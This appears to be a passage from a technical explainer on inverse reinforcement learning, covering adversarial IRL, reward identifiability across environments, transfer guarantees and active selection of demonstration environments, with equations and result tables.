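### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

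Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine built the state-only restriction into a method for neural networks in 2018, called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Like GAIL, it trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from the learner's. Its classifier has a special form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

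$D$ is the estimated probability that the transition came from the expert, and $\pi$ is the learner's current policy. The network $g$ is meant to become the reward, while $h$ absorbs the potential shaping. The method works as follows:

1. Train $g$ and $h$ so that the classifier separates the two sets of transitions as well as possible.
2. Improve the policy, using $\log D - \log(1-D)$ as its reward. This equals $f - \log\pi(a \mid s)$, so the policy maximises $f$ plus an entropy bonus.
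3. Repeat until the policy matches the expert's. The best classifier then outputs one half everywhere, which requires $f = \log\pi_E(a \mid s)$.
4. For a soft-optimal expert with $\lambda = 1$, a state-only reward and deterministic transitions, $\log\pi_E(a \mid s) = r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. This has the same form as $f$. If the environment is decomposable, the two can be equal only if $h = V + c$ and $g = r + (1-\gamma)c$ for some constant $c$.

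At the same point in training, GAIL's cost is constant across transitions. Adversarial IRL avoids this because its classifier includes the policy explicitly, so $f$ can still represent the expert's preferences.

Kang examines what happens without each assumption. If $g$ may also depend on the action, it can compensate for any choice of $h$, so the full ambiguity returns. If outcomes are uncertain, $f$ depends on which next state occurred but $\log\pi_E(a \mid s)$ does not, so an exact match may be impossible. A 2024 variant replaces $h(s')$ with its expected value under a learned model of the environment, which makes a match possible again but doesn't remove the ambiguity. If training stops before the policies match, $f$ partly describes the learner's current policy.

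Even in the ideal case, $f$ contains only the logarithms of the expert's action probabilities, which economists estimate directly from records. Any ability to transfer comes from the state-only restriction. Adversarial training is a way of applying that restriction to large problems, but it does not always succeed. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that adversarial IRL did badly on simulated robotics benchmarks with several tasks, even with plenty of demonstrations. They attribute this to optimal behaviour taking several distinct forms.

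### A known reward for one action

The economists' remedy is to fix the reward of one anchor action in each state. Kang prefers this to adversarial IRL because it allows rewards for actions and works when outcomes are uncertain.

The method recovers the correct reward only if the anchor is correct. In the two-button example, if the economist assumes that pressing right earns zero in every room, the method returns the button reward. If the economist instead assumes that it earns 1.11 in the prize room and zero elsewhere, the method returns the prize reward. Both assumptions fit the demonstrations perfectly, but they lead to opposite predictions after the swap.

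Calling the anchor a normalisation, as Kang does, is therefore fair for the original environment but misleading for a new one, where the anchor's value can determine the prediction. The method suits cases where outside evidence, such as the price of a new bus engine, supplies the anchor's value.

### The same expert under different conditions

Rather than assume more about the reward, the learner can watch the demonstrator in a second environment. The environments must have the same states and actions, and the demonstrator must have the same reward in both, but the transition probabilities or the discount rates differ. Cao and colleagues write the reward formula once for each environment and set the two equal:

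$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)}{\pi_2(a \mid s)} = V_2(s) - \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_2[V_2(s') \mid s,a] - V_1(s) + \gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_1[V_1(s') \mid s,a].$$

The left side is known, and each state and action gives one linear equation, with two unknown values per state. If solutions differ only by constants, the reward is determined up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that, conversely, the reward remains ambiguous if shaping it with one potential in one environment and with another potential in the other can give the same result.

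Several kinds of change would settle whether the demonstrator wants the prize:

| Change | Presses left for the button reward | Presses left for the prize reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| Swapped wires | 73% | 27% |
| Discount rate of 0.5 | 73% | 64% |
| Last step before a deadline | 73% | 50% |

A more impatient demonstrator cares less about a prize that arrives one step later. On the last step before a deadline, the prize would arrive too late, so a demonstrator who wants only the prize has no reason to prefer either button.

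A learner can infer a reward from how an agent acts under a deadline, without a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that this works if the reward stays the same over time, the learner knows the value of each final state, and the available actions can steer the agent in enough different ways. If transitions are deterministic, and the agent can remain in its starting state and can reach every other state within $d$ steps, a deadline $d+1$ steps away is enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

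In the two-button example, none of these changes shows how much the demonstrator likes the first room, because they still have to leave it and return. For two environments with the same discount rate, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns the requirement into a check on a matrix:

$$\text{rank}\,\big[\,E - \gamma P_1, \;\; E - \gamma P_2\,\big] = 2S - 1.$$

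$P_1$ and $P_2$ are the transition probabilities, with a row for each state and action and a column for each next state. $E$ has the same shape, with a 1 in the column of the current state. $S$ is the number of states. For the old and swapped wiring, the matrix would need rank 5, but it has rank 4.

### How different the environments must be

The rank condition assumes perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policies. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show that with finite data, the recovered reward can fail badly in a new environment even when the condition holds.

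Their example has two states, two actions and a discount rate of 0.9. The expert earns 1 for each step in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the expert does. In the other, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount $\beta$. The rank condition holds for any positive $\beta$.

If the learner returns the exact opposite of the true reward, the expert's behaviour in the first environment is still consistent with it, because the expert has no influence there. In the second environment the expert has almost no influence, so the reversed reward makes the behaviour suboptimal by an amount that shrinks with $\beta$ and may be too small to detect with limited data. But in a new environment where actions determine the next state, planning with the reversed reward loses about 4.81 in total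 value, where the total reward can be at most 10.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how different two environments are. The potential-shaping terms of each environment form a subspace, a flat surface through zero in the space of all rewards. The principal angles between two subspaces measure how closely their directions align. When the angle is small, a reward can be almost right in both environments and still be far from the true one. Similarly, if two lines cross at one degree, a point can be one centimetre from both lines and more than a metre from where they cross.

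They prove that a learner with two sufficiently different environments can obtain a reward that works under any transition probabilities, up to a chosen error. With a single environment, they can guarantee transfer only under small changes in the transitions. A reward learned in one environment may therefore still work for a robot whose wheels are slightly more slippery, but swapping the two buttons is too large a change for the guarantee to cover.

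### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations are often hard to obtain, so it helps to collect them where they reveal the most about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method for choosing among a fixed set of environments. The learner measures how sensitive the soft-optimal policy in each environment is to each possible change in the reward. It first visits every environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. The expert then repeatedly demonstrates in the environment that should add the most information.

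For a linear reward and $N$ demonstrations, the loss in a new environment is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d_*\, d_U}{N}\right) + O\big(g_\perp B^2\big),$$

where $d_U$ counts the independent directions of the reward that the training environments can reveal together, and $d_*$ is an effective dimension. $B$ limits the size of the weights. The first term shrinks with more demonstrations, and does not depend on how many environments there are once the first phase is over. The second term comes from directions that matter in the new environment but that none of the training environments reveal, which $g_\perp$ measures. More demonstrations in the same environments cannot reduce it.

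The researchers generated random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method had ten training environments available and received 100 trajectories from a soft-optimal expert, along with the expert's temperature. The researchers tested each method on 1,000 new environments with the same reward. In the "uniform" training sets, every pair of environments differed by a similar, large amount, while in the "mixed" sets some pairs were much more alike than others. The table gives the largest loss over the new environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

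| Method | Where the expert demonstrated | Loss, uniform sets | Loss, mixed sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, active from the start | Most informative environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, two-phase | Each in turn, then most informative | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, environment design | Where the current reward should do worst | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, round-robin | Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, fixed environment | One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
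| GAIL | One environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behavioural cloning | One environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME, a robust imitation method | Several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

The five IRL rows use the same entropy-regularised min-max objective and the same number of trajectories, so the differences between them come from where the expert demonstrated. In the uniform sets, using ten environments instead of one reduced the loss from 18.18 to 3.15, and active selection of the environments reduced it only slightly further. In the mixed sets, visiting all ten in turn reduced the loss from 24.36 to 19.59, while active selection reduced it to 12.63.

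When the demonstrations came from one environment, IRL transferred worse than behavioural cloning, even though IRL computed a new policy for each test environment and cloning reused its old one. So planning with a badly chosen reward can be worse than copying the demonstrations. GAIL did even worse, so the choice of method can matter, although GAIL is not designed to recover a reward. The experiment did not test maximum likelihood or feature matching without entropy.

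The researchers also tested mazes with 49 squares and three goals of unknown value. Active selection from 100 random mazes needed 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case loss that round-robin reached with 100 trajectories. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A soft-optimal expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that the squares it can reach are equally rewarding. This inference depends heavily on the behaviour model. A real person might explore systematically or give up, and the learner would then wrongly infer preferences from that behaviour.

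### Demonstrations of related tasks

Gleave and Habryka tested a different kind of transfer, in which the environment stays the same and the reward changes. On a 9 × 9 grid, one expert liked silver, another liked gold and a third liked both. The learner had 1,000 trajectories for each of two experts and only a few for the third. It used maximum causal entropy for all three, with a penalty that pulled each expert's weights towards the average.

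This method found a near-optimal policy in all five runs after two trajectories from the third expert. Maximum causal entropy without the other experts' data needed at least 50 trajectories, even in its best run. The improvement required both the additional demonstrations and the assumption that the experts' rewards were similar but not identical. When the researchers fitted a single reward to all the demonstrations, the learner never earned a positive total for the expert who liked only silver or the one who liked only gold.
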